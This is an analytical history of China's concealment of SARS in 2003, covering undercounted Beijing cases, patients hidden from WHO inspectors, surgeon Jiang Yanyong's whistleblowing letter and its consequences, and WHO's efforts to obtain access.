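In Lee and McKibbin's recurring scenario, the extra risk investors saw in China accounts for 1.48 of the 2.34 percentage points of lost output. They thought that the government's "fragmented and nontransparent" response had worried investors, but the 1.48 points cover every reason for seeing China as riskier. Investors do not seem to have stayed away for long. Foreign investment was on course to grow by only 1.5% in 2003, compared with 13% the year before, but the value of newly signed investment contracts rose by 39%.

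Garrett thought the Chinese public's loss of trust in the government made the panic worse, because official statements could not calm people and any rumour seemed just as credible. Thousands of students fled Beijing after text messages claimed that the authorities would lock them up. Some would have left anyway, but a trusted government could have refuted the rumour.

Silence probably cost China more than it saved, though by how much is unknown. It also cost Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore a good deal, but Guangdong's officials had no reason to count those losses. Their own province suffered too, because WHO's advisory for Guangdong was in force throughout the trade fair, although the outbreak there had peaked two months earlier. If the officials had been frank in February, the worst of the fear might have passed before the buyers were due.

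## How Beijing's case count was kept low

Officials in Beijing had political and economic reasons to report as few SARS patients as possible, and in mid-April 2003 the Ministry of Health acknowledged only about a tenth of the city's patients. Army hospitals did not share their numbers, officials used a strict definition of the disease, and reports stalled between city offices. Some hospitals also moved patients to hide them from WHO inspectors, according to doctors who worked there.

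### The official figures and the real ones

Beijing eventually counted 2,521 probable cases. Liang and Mi (2004), in *Epidemiological features of severe acute respiratory syndrome in Beijing*, placed 2.7% of them in March and 13.6% in the first half of April, or about 68 cases by 31 March and 411 by 15 April. The estimates below for the days between assume that the total grew by about 12% a day. This is reasonable because Cowling, Ho and Leung (2007), in *Effectiveness of control measures during the SARS epidemic in Beijing*, found that case numbers rose exponentially until 16 April. The estimate for 20 April assumes that the cases in the next phase were spread evenly, at about 94 a day.

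| Date | Official figure for Beijing | Estimated probable cases so far | Estimate divided by official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 | About 100 | 8 |
| 8–9 April | 19 to 22 | About 180 to 200 | 9 |
| 14 April | 37 | About 365 | 10 |
| 20 April | 339 confirmed, 402 suspected | About 880 | 2.6, or 1.2 with suspected cases |

The official count of Beijing's SARS cases tripled between 3 and 14 April 2003, while the estimated total rose a little under fourfold. Officials seem to have been counting a small part of the epidemic that grew along with the rest.

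Ordinary delay explains some of the gap. Liang and Mi do not say whether they dated cases by the day patients fell ill or the day they entered hospital. If they used the first, many of these patients were still at home when the ministry gave its figures. Patients in early April took about six days on average to reach hospital, and hospitals in one district took about two more to report them. At 12% growth a day, an eight-day lag would cut the count to under 40% of the true total. Honest officials might then have known of about 37 cases on 3 April and 140 on 14 April, still three to four times what the ministry announced.

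Dongcheng, in the centre of the city, was the district with the two-day lag. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2003), in *Epidemiological Characteristics of An Outbreak of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, counted its probable and suspected cases by the day people fell ill. There were 39 by the end of March, 82 by 10 April and 202 by 20 April. Some of these people lived in other districts, and the team found about 70 of the cases through channels other than daily reports. Even so, Dongcheng, one of 18 districts, had three times as many cases by 31 March as the health minister reported for the whole city on 3 April.

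News reports differ on the official figures for 20 April. PBS NewsHour's *Beijing Mayor Fired Over Handling of SARS* (2003) gives a rise from 37 to 339. An AFP report in Dawn gives a rise from 44 to 346, along with 402 suspected cases and 18 deaths. The increase is 302 in both reports, and AFP's figures may be seven higher because it included seven patients that others left out. AFP also says the number rose ninefold, which matches the PBS figures, but its own figures give a rise of a little under eightfold.

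The corrected figure was also incomplete. By the end of that week, the official total was close to 1,000.

### The army's hospitals

The army's 16 hospitals withheld their SARS figures from the ministry until mid-April. They made up only 9% of the city's hospitals but had many of the earliest patients. According to Liang and colleagues, the first case identified in the city was a 27-year-old businesswoman who had fallen ill while travelling in Guangdong. She entered a military hospital and later moved to an infectious disease hospital. Ten staff at the two hospitals caught the virus, as did eight of her relatives, friends and close colleagues, and both her parents died.

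The army's No. 309 Hospital admitted many of the patients who followed and was full by early April. New patients then went to No. 302, an army hospital that specialised in infectious diseases. *A comparative epidemiologic analysis of SARS in Hong Kong, Beijing and Taiwan* (Lau, Hsiung et al., 2010) includes records of 126 probable cases from No. 309 and 111 from No. 302. Together these are about 9% of the city's final total, but the army's share was much larger at the start. If Jiang Yanyong was right that No. 309 had 60 patients in early April, it had about half the estimated cases in the city. The army's cases were probably the largest single omission from Beijing's count at that point.

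Unreported cases in army hospitals explain less of the undercount by around 12 April, when a reporter for TIME (2003) got into the infectious disease section of You'an Hospital, a civilian hospital in Beijing. A patient there, a nurse at the army's 301 Hospital, told him that the building held at least 100 SARS patients, and another nurse gave the same number. The health ministry's figure for the whole city was then between 22 and 37. Some of the patients at You'an had come from army hospitals, so officials may have thought the army should report them. That would not excuse the omission, since a civilian hospital was treating them.

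The nurse who worked at You'an also said that at least a quarter of SARS patients died, but Liang and Mi put the death rate in Beijing at 7.6%. Hospital staff could count the patients around them but knew much less about the epidemic as a whole, so their patient numbers are more reliable than their other claims.

### Who counted as a case

More than half of the 741 patients that the ministry announced on 20 April were suspected cases. Ministry officials had contradicted each other on whether its earlier totals included such patients. At a briefing on 10 April, Qi Xiaoqiu, the head of its disease control department, said that the official statistics covered confirmed and suspected cases. Minutes later, a vice-minister, Ma Xiaowei, said that the numbers he had given covered only confirmed ones. Ma's version fits the later figures better, because a total that included suspected cases would have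 been an even larger undercount.

China also had stricter rules for confirming cases than other places did. TIME reported that only researchers at the disease-control centres, not the doctors treating the patients, could officially diagnose SARS. Doctors in Shanghai said that many of their suspected cases would have been confirmed under Hong Kong's rules, and the magazine reported that Beijing had counted cases in the same strict way.

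The rules for classifying cases may also have been circular. *Assessment of Impacts of Public Health Interventions on the SARS Epidemic* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2005) gives China's definition of 3 May. Under it, a patient with no known contact with a SARS case and no link to a known cluster could be a probable case only after visiting or living in a place where SARS was known to be spreading. But in mid-April, medical authorities still maintained that most cases outside Guangdong were "imported". If Beijing officially had no spread of its own, a resident with a fever, pneumonia on an X-ray and no known contact would have been at most a suspected case. This could have halved the count, because about half the probable patients who entered Beijing's hospitals before May had no known contact with another patient. This is an inference from the definition, which the ministry had adjusted slightly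 during the outbreak, and there is no record of how doctors applied it in early April.

Strict criteria also had a medical justification, because there was no reliable quick test and counting every feverish patient would have inflated the total. Dongcheng's hospitals reported 572 cases, and doctors later decided that 99 of them were something else, mostly colds or ordinary pneumonia. Those corrections removed about a sixth of Dongcheng's reported cases, whereas the ministry's figures for the whole city left out around nine-tenths.

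### Reports that stalled inside the city

Beijing's health bureau reportedly held data that its own disease-control centre lacked. The centre's freedom to act was also limited, because such centres reported to the local party boss before reporting to the ministry, according to TIME.

A 2005 study by Liang and colleagues found that before 13 April 2003, the time between a patient's admission and the hospital's report was long and irregular. They thought that staff either lacked the skill to recognise an unknown disease or had little motivation to report it, and that the system was not designed to detect one. The lead author was a deputy director of the city's health bureau, which lends some credibility to his acknowledgement that reporting was late, but he had less reason to discuss whether anyone had told hospitals to withhold reports.

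From 13 April, the average reporting interval never exceeded a day. If the dates in the records are right, hospitals told the disease-control centre about several hundred patients over the following week. But the ministry's public figure for Beijing was still 37 when TIME reported on it on 18 April, so slow reporting by hospitals cannot explain that week's figures. Someone above the hospitals had better information and did not publish it. However, staff may have filled in some of the dates later, which would make the reporting look quicker than it was.

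### The patients hidden from WHO's inspectors

WHO had permission to inspect Beijing's hospitals for five days, and its team visited No. 309 on 15 April. Three days later, TIME's *Beijing Hoodwinks WHO Inspectors* (2003) reported that the hospital had moved more than 40 confirmed SARS patients to the Zihuachun Hotel, on its grounds, a few hours before the team arrived. A doctor at the hospital said that 46 patients had been moved, that about ten others had stayed in the ward, and that the hotel was being disinfected.

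The inspectors announced their visit to the China-Japan Friendship Hospital, a civilian hospital, at the last minute. Staff put 31 SARS patients into ambulances, which drove around the city until the inspectors had left. All 31 were doctors, nurses or other employees of the hospital. According to a woman who telephoned the magazine, the drive lasted several hours, and nurses were furious at being shut in with contagious patients.

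A doctor at the hospital confirmed the story, saying that the hospital had 56 confirmed patients and that the 25 who were not employees had stayed in their beds during the inspection. The staff had caught the virus in late March from a Taiwanese patient who later died. Hospital officials may have hidden the employees because so many sick staff would have shown that the virus was spreading inside Beijing, but this is a guess.

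The same doctor said the hospital had reported only 41 of the 56 patients to the authorities, which would mean it hid 15 from its superiors as well as 31 from WHO. But the ministry was announcing only 37 cases for the whole of Beijing. If the doctor was right, and the hospital had sent its report by then, officials above the hospital had dropped some of those cases.

The evidence about No. 302 is thinner. It comes from a letter by one informed medical source, who said the hospital had moved all but a handful of nearly recovered patients out of its two SARS wings. According to the source, several severely ill patients had gone to a wing not meant for infectious lung diseases, but the source did not know where the others were. The WHO team met officials at No. 302 but did not tour the wards.

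All of these sources are anonymous, but the magazine had a tip and separate confirmation from a doctor for both No. 309 and the China-Japan Friendship Hospital. When it asked for comment, a man at No. 309 said the hospital was not answering questions and hung up. A spokeswoman for the China-Japan Friendship Hospital referred the reporter to the city's health bureau, which referred him to an English-language SARS hotline. Officials do not seem to have confirmed or denied the account afterward.

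Later evidence makes the story more believable. The records that Lau and colleagues used show that No. 309 was full of SARS patients by early April, and the doctor's numbers there (46 moved and about ten left) come close to Jiang's 60. Two days after the story appeared, the government admitted to hundreds of missing cases. Officials also tried to keep facts from WHO in Shanxi province. A reporter there overheard a hospital director tell staff that the party's propaganda authorities had ordered them not to talk about SARS to the media, the public or any visiting WHO experts, according to Beech (2003).

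TIME's later investigation, *Tale Of Two Countries*, reported that WHO's experts were told the China-Japan Friendship Hospital had only two suspected cases. That is hard to reconcile with 25 confirmed patients being in their beds during the visit. The hospital may have had two suspected cases besides the confirmed ones, or the later article may have got this detail wrong. Both accounts include the central claim that the hospital sent infected staff away in ambulances.

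Karl Taro Greenfeld, the editor of the magazine's Asian edition, told CNN that his reporters had counted patients in hospitals and found the official total too low by at least a factor of ten (CNN's *Hidden SARS?* (2003)). That agrees well with the estimate for 14 April. He also called it a systematic cover-up that "apparently went pretty high", but he based this on which officials had lost their posts.

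### What the low count cost hospitals

The low official figures left hospital staff unprepared. On 7 April, four days after the minister reported 12 cases, a SARS patient arrived in the emergency room of Peking University People's Hospital. TIME reported that the doctors had not been properly trained to handle such an infectious disease because the city was still denying that it had a problem. They set up a makeshift isolation ward, but it did not work, and about 20 patients and 70 medical staff caught the virus. The authorities quarantined the hospital and its roughly 2,000 employees. A department head said it had been "hard to do the right thing" before the government gave accurate numbers.

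Liang and colleagues describe an unnamed large hospital that closed on 23 April after 41 of its health workers became probable cases. This may be the hospital in the magazine's report, in which case the magazine's figure of 70 probably included suspected cases. Health workers caught SARS in more than 70 of Beijing's hospitals. They made up 18.7% of the probable patients admitted in March and April and 10.7% of those admitted from May, after the city had provided protective equipment and training.

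*Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003*, by Shen, Ning and colleagues (2004), traces one chain of infection. A 62-year-old woman had been in hospital with diabetes since February. The hospital treated a SARS patient in late March, and the woman developed a fever on 5 April. Her doctors treated her for possible tuberculosis, and she died a week later. Of her 74 close contacts, 33 fell ill, including eight relatives who became ill on the day she died. The hospital had no isolation procedures for SARS, and five infected patients stayed there and passed the virus to their visitors and caregivers. In all, 76 people caught the virus through her, and 14 died.

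Secrecy was only part of the reason SARS spread in the hospital. Shen and colleagues note that ordinary tuberculosis precautions, which the hospital did not take, would also have limited it. But the hospital's staff had already treated one SARS patient, and a clear warning might have made them suspect the disease when a second person on the wards developed pneumonia.

Cowling and colleagues used the dates on which 1,896 patients fell ill to estimate how many people each patient infected. The number stayed at about three until 11 April, then began to drop, just after the city started tracing contacts on 9 April and made SARS a reportable disease on 10 April. By 20 April, when the government told the public how large the epidemic was, the number was only slightly above one and the epidemic was almost under control. The timing suggests that measures inside the health system did more to stop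 the virus than the announcement did, although growing alarm among doctors and patients may also have helped.

Those measures came five weeks after the first case. In early April, Beijing's total was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a week by Liang and Mi's figures, and Dongcheng's by about 1.7. If the city had taken the same steps a week sooner and they had worked equally well, the epidemic would have been smaller by about that factor. By this rough calculation, some 1,000 to 1,400 of the 2,521 patients would not have fallen ill, and perhaps 80 to 110 of the 192 who died would have lived. The reduction could have been smaller, because a few highly infectious patients caused many of the cases and chance played a large part.

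### Who knew what by 7 April

The army's health officials knew the most. Their staff had attended a briefing on SARS in early March, if Jiang's account is right, and No. 309 was full a month later. It is not known how much they told the army's commanders.

Parts of the city government also had good information. Dongcheng's patients took 4.3 days on average to reach hospital, and hospitals took 2.1 days to report them. Most of the 39 people who had fallen ill there by the end of March should therefore have been in the district's files by 7 April. It is less clear what the mayor, Meng Xuenong, knew when he claimed on 10 April that officials had "full control" of the disease. When the party removed him, it accused him of failing to gather information and trace infections. In Yanzhong Huang's account, the city hid the facts from the central leadership, which would mean that Meng or his colleagues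 were dishonest. Party leaders had an interest in the milder charge of negligence, since it left open the question of who else had known.

The evidence that the ministry knew its Beijing count was too low is stronger for mid-April than for 7 April. On about 17 April, a retired senior doctor told TIME that she had seen an internal ministry report of 200 to 300 confirmed cases in Beijing, based on hospitals' own accounts. Another internal document showed more than 100 new cases in the previous ten days. If both were right, the hospitals' figures would have totalled between 100 and 200 on about 7 April, when the ministry was admitting to around 19, though the ministry may not have collected those figures until later. John Pomfret reported that Premier Wen Jiabao raised the army's missing cases with the Chinese CDC on 7 April. If he was right, the ministry had good reason to know from then on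 that its Beijing total was incomplete, because the Chinese CDC was part of the ministry's own system. The ministry went on publishing the total without saying that it was incomplete.

Wen had relied on the ministry's briefing on 2 April and may well have believed it. If Pomfret was right, Wen knew by 7 April that the army's patients were missing from the count, though perhaps not how many there were. An official familiar with leadership briefings told TIME that senior leaders must have known they were giving false assurances, but that "the pressure to say everything is under control is enormous". The official did not say which leaders, or what they had seen. Wen had also visited You'an Hospital by 12 April. It is unclear whether anyone there told him how many SARS patients the hospital had, but the ministry's figure for Beijing was still 37 almost a week later.

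## Jiang Yanyong's letter

On 8 April 2003, Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at the army's No. 301 Hospital in Beijing, publicly contradicted the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, who had reported 12 SARS cases in the city five days earlier. Jiang said that one army hospital alone had 60.

Jiang came from a wealthy Shanghai banking family and joined the Communist Party and the army as a young man. The New Republic's *The Last Hero of Tiananmen*, an extract from a book by the journalist Philip Pan, traces his career. He started work at the No. 301 hospital in 1957. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of political persecution, he was beaten and imprisoned in the hospital because of his family background. He then spent five years on a prison farm in Qinghai, in western China.

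By 1989, Jiang was the hospital's chief of general surgery, and his former patients included senior officials and their relatives. When the army killed hundreds of people while crushing that year's Tiananmen Square protests, he resisted pressure to endorse the crackdown, and the hospital eased him into retirement. But it kept him on its committee of experts and still called him in for difficult cases, which is how he heard that "atypical pneumonia" was spreading from patients to staff. (Mulvenon and Fewsmith both call him the former head of the whole hospital, but he described himself as a former department chief.)

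### How the letter reached *Time*

Jiang was watching television on 3 April when Zhang gave the figure of 12 cases. He spoke to doctors and nurses at three army hospitals, who were as angry as he was. On 4 April, he sent a statement to China Central Television, the state broadcaster, and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster, but neither replied.

Friends passed the statement on. On 8 April, one of them asked Susan Jakes, a *Time* reporter in Beijing, to call back from a phone outside her office, and then told her about the statement. As she recalls in her Michigan Public article, it was a single page of five paragraphs, with Jiang's name and two home telephone numbers at the top. Before she met him, another source let her listen in on a conversation with a relative at a military hospital, and the relative's account matched Jiang's in nearly every detail.

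They met that afternoon in a hotel tea house, where Jiang updated and corrected her copy. She offered to leave out his name, but he refused because he thought people would be more likely to believe a signed statement. The magazine published the story online that night. Some accounts date it to 9 April, perhaps because most of the world's press picked it up that day.

The published text differs slightly from the one the broadcasters received. The excerpts in TIME (2003) mention patients who entered hospital on 6 April, two days after Jiang first wrote. According to Mulvenon, the original message reported six deaths at No. 309 Hospital, while TIME printed seven.

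### What he claimed

Jiang's main claim was that No. 309 had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died, and was full. No. 302, which was taking the overflow, had admitted five severely ill patients from the People's Armed Police. This fits a separate report in PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003), in which a receptionist at the police force's own hospital said it had closed in early April after staff fell ill.

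He also described how the disease had reached the army's hospitals. Around the start of the National People's Congress in March, No. 301 sent an old man with suspected SARS to No. 302. The man infected ten doctors and nurses there and died within two days. His wife died soon afterwards. Health ministry officials then called a meeting of hospital leaders, told them that Beijing had SARS cases, and forbade them to publicise this.

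According to Jakes, the minister had said that all 12 of Beijing's patients caught the disease elsewhere. The ten infections among staff at No. 302 contradict this and nearly equal his total for the city.

The letter's most damaging claim is about the ministry's meeting. If it is true, the ministry knew by early March that SARS was spreading in Beijing and chose to conceal it. Jiang's account is second-hand, since he heard about the meeting from colleagues, but another doctor confirmed to *Time* that there had been a briefing and an order to keep quiet. Neither account shows that the ministry knew how many SARS patients the army had a month later.

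### Checking his numbers

Several totals attributed to Jiang circulated that spring. A May commentary in The Japan Times gave a figure for his own hospital, and other reports combined figures from several hospitals.

| Source | Cases | Deaths | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, 8 April | 60 | 7 | No. 309 alone |
| PBS NewsHour, 9 April | 106 | At least 7 | Beijing, based on staff at two hospitals |
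| Mulvenon, citing *Time* | At least 120 | 6 | Three army hospitals by 9 April |
| The Japan Times, May | 50 | Not given | No. 301 alone |

The first three case totals are consistent if they cover one, two and three hospitals. No. 309 would then have had 60 patients, No. 302 about 46, and No. 301 at least 14. The 50 patients given for No. 301 do not fit, and the commentary may have attributed another hospital's patients to it. The death counts are also inconsistent, since three hospitals cannot have had fewer deaths than one of them. Someone probably reused the figure of six from Jiang's first version.

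Later data broadly support him. The estimate based on Liang and Mi's study gives Beijing about 180 to 200 probable cases by 8–9 April, so 120 in the army's hospitals would have been roughly three-fifths of the total, a large but not implausible share so early in the city's outbreak. Records from Nos. 302 and 309 include 237 probable cases for the whole epidemic. If 106 of these patients had arrived by 9 April, the two hospitals had admitted almost half their eventual total. Some of Jiang's patients may have been suspected cases, which would lower the share.

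The old man and his wife were probably the parents of the businesswoman who was the city's first identified patient, since her parents also both died and ten hospital staff were infected in that cluster too. If so, Jiang gave the correct number of infected staff but either did not know about the daughter or left her out.

A WHO team visited hospitals Nos. 301 and 309 and on 16 April called Jiang's allegations "very credible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS*. The team could not release what it had seen without the defence ministry's permission. Alan Schnur, a WHO disease expert in Beijing, estimated that the city had 100 to 200 cases. A week earlier, Jiang had given a figure within that range for the army's hospitals alone.

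The health ministry did not directly dispute the figure of 60 patients. Its spokesman told Reuters that army hospitals were independent and that Zhang had no power over them, according to a BBC report reposted on a Chinese forum as *老中医揭露中国当局隐瞒SARS真相* (2003). But ministry officials also said their figures included the military hospitals. If that was true, the ministry had either left out most of the army's cases or accepted false numbers. Otherwise, the minister had presented a partial count as the total for the whole city.

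### Why this disclosure worked

People had been contradicting the official account since February. But the text messages in Guangzhou were anonymous and gave no figures anyone could check, so provincial officials could calm the public with their own version.

Jiang's letter named hospitals and gave numbers of patients, so a reporter could telephone No. 309 and WHO could ask to see the hospital. The duty officer who told *Time* he "wasn't clear about this matter" had been asked about a specific number of patients in his own building, which was harder to dismiss than a rumour.

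His signature probably mattered more than any figure in the letter. TIME (2003), which named him its Asian Newsmaker of the year that December, argued that anonymous challenges to official claims were common in China and that the line with his name and telephone number mattered most. His position added to the signature's effect because officials could not easily dismiss him as a crank or a foreign agent. He had been a party member for about 50 years, held a rank equivalent to that of an American major general, and had treated the families of people who ran the country.

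Jiang also knew people inside the army's hospitals. An equally brave doctor in a civilian hospital could have reported the cases in his own ward but would have known little about the army's patients.

Jiang also had less to lose than most doctors. The hospital had already sidelined him over Tiananmen, so his superiors could not threaten to deny him a promotion. They could still have punished him under the secrecy rules, and he told Jakes that he was prepared for the consequences. He seems to have understood the career pressures on others. The reposted BBC report quotes his guess that the minister was ambitious and so had to lie.

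Jiang needed a foreign outlet. He tried Chinese-language television first, and almost nobody would have heard of him if he had stopped there. *Time* could check the story and publish it within a day without approval from Chinese censors. WHO experts were already in Beijing, and foreign governments were deciding whether their citizens should travel there, so those best placed to act on the story were paying attention.

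### How much the letter caused

Jakes wrote in her December article that without Jiang the government "might not have been forced to deal forthrightly with the disease". Other doctors came forward after him, and some revealed how hospitals had hidden patients from WHO's inspectors. Yanzhong Huang, in the Institute of Medicine volume, calls the effect in Beijing "a political earthquake". Mulvenon, more cautiously, thinks the government's reversal was partly a result of Jiang's action, and counts the exposure of the army's cases among the most important reasons for it.

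Jakes broke the story, so she has some reason to rate it highly. Part of her argument is weak because she counts a WHO travel advisory among the letter's effects. The WHO issued its advisory for Hong Kong and Guangdong before Jiang wrote the letter, and its advisory for Beijing after the government had corrected its figures.

The main evidence that change was already under way is Premier Wen Jiabao's reported complaint on 7 April that the army was not reporting its cases. Pomfret's *In China's Crisis Has A Political Edge* (2003) appeared on 27 April and relied on unnamed sources. In the version Mulvenon cites, a participant in the meeting recalled that Li Liming, head of the Chinese CDC, told Wen that Beijing would never have had an epidemic if they had controlled the military hospitals from the start. Fewsmith takes the exchange as a sign that frustration had been building before Jiang spoke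 publicly.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, by 27 April, officials close to Wen had good reason to portray him as someone who had been deceived and had begun to act on his own. Pomfret's sources did say that Beijing's city authorities had kept the central government uninformed, and Henk Bekedam, WHO's representative in China, agreed that "the center really did not know". Second, Wen spoke before *Time* published the letter but three days after Jiang had sent it to the state broadcaster, where an editor might well have passed a signed accusation against a minister up to the party. Nobody has reported that Wen saw the letter, but his complaint may not have been independent of Jiang.

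Whatever Wen knew privately, the ministry did not correct its public figures at first, even after *Time* published Jiang's letter. Six days later, it was still admitting to only about a tenth of the estimated cases. Zhang was given a senior role in a new SARS task force on 18 April, ten days after Jiang had accused him of giving false figures.

The letter probably had its effect mostly through WHO. On 9 April, Bekedam said there were "many rumors and no clear answers", and his team did not yet have permission to visit Beijing's hospitals. A week later, the team had visited two of the hospitals Jiang had named and had told reporters that the army's cases were missing from the official count. WHO might have asked for access anyway, but Jiang had told it which hospitals to check and given it a figure to compare with the official one.

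Without the letter, the government would probably still have had to admit to a much larger epidemic, because the number of patients was doubling about every six days and too many hospital staff knew. The admission might have come some weeks later, or in small steps that attracted less attention. It is much harder to judge how many infections a later or slower admission would have caused. The city began tracing contacts and made SARS reportable within two days of publication. The letter may have prompted those measures, but the city may equally have been preparing them for days.

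### Praise and punishment

By the end of 9 April, after Jiang had taken calls from dozens of reporters, the army told him to stop talking to foreigners. He still passed information to Jakes the following week, when hospitals were hiding patients from WHO. In early May, he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he was not afraid and wanted the world to know the truth, according to Rediff's *Ex-Chinese doc not afraid of telling truth on SARS* (2003). By mid-May, the Hong Kong press was reporting that the army had put him under surveillance, that he needed his hospital's permission to speak to any journalist, and that an internal circular had criticised him.

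Jakes remembers that Jiang's name was briefly on newspaper front pages and his picture on billboards. Mulvenon dates the first acknowledgement of him in official media to June, when *Beijing Weekly* put him on its cover. The army does not seem to have treated the people who hid its patients any more harshly than it treated Jiang. RUSI's *The PLA and the SARS Crisis*, written during the epidemic, found no sign that any officer had been punished.

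Jiang's success made him feel guilty about 1989. On the night of the killings, his operating rooms had received 89 people with gunshot wounds in two hours, and he had said little about it in public since. In February 2004, he sent 80 copies of a letter to senior officials, asking the party to admit that it had been wrong. According to AsiaNews' *Sars doctor urges government to reconsider its June 4 verdict* (2004), news of the letter came out during that year's National People's Congress. China Digital Times' *Chinese SARS Hero Urges Party to Admit Error for '89 Massacre* quotes the letter as saying that "the policy of placing stability above all else can only create greater instability," which applied equally well to the silence of March 2003.

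On 1 June 2004, soldiers seized Jiang and his wife on their way to a visa interview at the American embassy. The army held him for seven weeks, while officials interrogated him and pressed him to retract the letter. He went on hunger strike. He would go no further than writing a comparison of the crackdown to cancer surgery, with both harms and benefits. He was then under house arrest until March 2005, although the government never charged him with a crime.

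When Pan last visited him, Jiang turned up the television in case the flat was bugged and whispered that he was trying not to provoke the government, because he hoped it would let him visit his daughter in California. In 2009, he said he was barred from travelling abroad, according to Chen's Reuters obituary. Surveillance continued until he died on 11 March 2023, aged 91, while that year's congress was in session. State media did not report his death, and censors blocked even his name, according to LAist's *Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS*. His daughter-in-law said she was "not allowed" to attend the funeral, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Doctor who exposed China's 2003 SARS cover-up dies at 91* (2023).

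Jiang's case gave other doctors reason both to speak out and to be careful. In 2003 he broke the rules, forced a correction and escaped serious punishment, which Jakes suspects emboldened him to write about Tiananmen. But most of the doctors who followed him that April withheld their names, even as the government was giving way. They evidently did not expect the same treatment, and the events of 2004 justified their caution. Jiang's fame had protected him only while the party's new leaders had a use for the truth about SARS, and no law protected him afterwards.

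His example was also hard to copy. The doctors most likely to notice a new disease first work on ordinary wards, and most are younger, unknown and dependent on their hospitals for a career. Jakes wondered what would have happened in Wuhan if someone as senior as Jiang had spoken out early in the COVID-19 outbreak, when the authorities silenced the doctor Li Wenliang.

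## The World Health Organization's pressure on China

Jiang's figures reached WHO, which had no power to make China tell it anything about SARS. WHO could ask questions, send experts wherever China allowed them, and publish what it learned. It did all three between 10 February and 23 April 2003, with very uneven results.

### What China owed WHO

The International Health Regulations of 1969 covered cholera, plague and yellow fever but not SARS. (The 2005 version is far broader.) The international lawyer Fidler (2004), in *China Confronts Public Health's 'New World Order'*, looked for another duty that China might have broken and found none. WHO's constitution obliges members to pay their contributions and file certain general reports, but not to cooperate on infectious diseases.

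Customary law, the unwritten rules that states consistently follow because they believe they must, was no more help. States had always dealt with disease reporting through treaties, which they often broke. The closest analogy was the principle in environmental law that a state must control pollution that harms its neighbours. Fidler doubts that it applies, because states routinely let pollution cross borders and so can hardly be following a custom against it. A breach would also be hard to define, since Guangdong did act against the disease, though mostly in secret.

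Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, said that China's behaviour had caused deaths in other countries. That may be true, even though China had broken no international law. The law did not prevent China from being open, and most of the other affected countries shared their figures freely.

A longer list of diseases might not have changed much. Governments often failed to report even the three diseases on the list, usually because they feared how other countries would react.

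In 2001, WHO's member states approved its use of information from unofficial sources, so it could ask a government about an outbreak before the government reported it.

### Forty-one days

On 10 February, the son of a former WHO employee in China e-mailed WHO's Beijing office about an infectious disease in Guangdong. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, a commentary by two senior WHO disease-control officials, reports that the e-mail described a disease said to have killed more than 100 people (Heymann and Rodier, 2004). WHO immediately asked the Chinese government about it and received a first report from the ministry on 11 February, the day the province admitted to five deaths. According to WHO's timeline, it learned on 12 February that the outbreak had reached six cities and that tests for influenza viruses were negative.

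The quick reply was probably a coincidence, because text messages about a deadly flu had been spreading in Guangzhou for two days and the province was already preparing to announce the outbreak.

WHO wrote to the Chinese authorities on 12 February, and on 14 February the ministry assured it that the disease was under control. WHO wrote again on 17 February and asked on 20 February to send a team. The ministry allowed experts to come to Beijing but not to Guangdong, where the patients were.

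Chan and colleagues record that on 11 March, WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, asked its representative in China to tell the health ministry that member states were worried about the lack of information. Hong Kong reported its hospital outbreak to WHO on the same day. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, and by the 13th the health minister had accepted a mission to examine the Guangdong outbreak. These events were too close together for their dates to show which of them led him to accept. On 17 March, China was still insisting that Guangdong's outbreak was "well under control", and the experts had to wait another two weeks to go there.

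WHO named the disease SARS in a second alert on 15 March. Soon afterwards, it advised that travel restrictions were unnecessary and said that the vast majority of cases were in Hong Kong and Hanoi, with Singapore third, according to UN News' *WHO advises no travel restrictions despite outbreak of respiratory disease*. Guangdong had had more than 1,000 patients by then, far more than those places combined, but nobody had established that they had the same disease. As long as Chinese officials could blame chlamydia for the Guangdong cases, they could treat WHO's alerts as being about other places.

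WHO and Chinese officials had a tense meeting on 22 March. Within six days, the government had begun to admit how far the disease had spread, and on 27 and 28 March the two sides agreed that the Guangdong cases were SARS. After a month of very small concessions, this looks like an effect of having WHO's experts present, though two other changes may also have contributed. The National People's Congress had closed on 18 March, and CIDRAP's *Chinese pneumonia outbreak linked to SARS* reported that the latest laboratory findings did not support chlamydia as the cause.

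The experts still saw only what officials showed them. On 31 March, they spent the day at Beijing's disease-control centre reading the records of all 10 cases the city had reported. They could use these records to check whether the 10 patients had SARS, but not to find unreported cases. Later data suggest that the true number of cases was about seven times as high. City officials said they had strengthened surveillance by adding 11 hospitals to those that reported atypical pneumonia. WHO published this account the same week and put the total at 50 reporting hospitals, although Beijing had 175 hospitals.

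China gave the WHO team permission to visit Guangdong on 2 April, 41 days after the first request. The team produced its interim report in six days. If China had agreed in February, a similar report could have appeared in early March, about when Beijing's outbreak began and perhaps a week before Hong Kong's hospital outbreak came to light. The report would have come too late for the guests of the Metropole Hotel, whom the doctor from Guangzhou infected the day after WHO's request. It could still have warned hospitals in Beijing and Hong Kong, which trusted WHO, though the team would not yet have known the cause of the disease and would have had less to say about it.

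### Two announcements on one day

On 2 April, WHO took its most drastic step so far, recommending that people consider postponing all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. It had issued travel warnings during wars and other conflicts, but never before because of a disease, according to PBS NewsHour (2003). The announcement that its team could go to Guangdong came at the same time (UN News, 2003).

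The advisory probably did not make China let WHO in, since the government could hardly have reacted to it within hours. It was probably not meant to punish China for keeping WHO out, either. The main reasons that David Heymann, WHO's head of communicable diseases, gave for it concerned Hong Kong. Travellers had caught the disease there as recently as 25 March, and more than 100 people in one tower block at the Amoy Gardens estate had fallen ill without any clear explanation. The Independent reported that Heymann suspected something in the environment, such as lift buttons or the sewage system.

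The government might have granted access in response to the threat of a travel advisory. According to Chan and colleagues, WHO issued the advisory without China's consent, which leaves open whether it gave notice. *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*, an article in WHO's bulletin, attributes the access to international pressure more generally, which seems the safer explanation. The American CDC had already advised against travel to all of mainland China on 29 March, and the State Council held its first meeting on SARS on 2 April. Access was probably part of a change of course that leaders had decided on before WHO issued the advisory.

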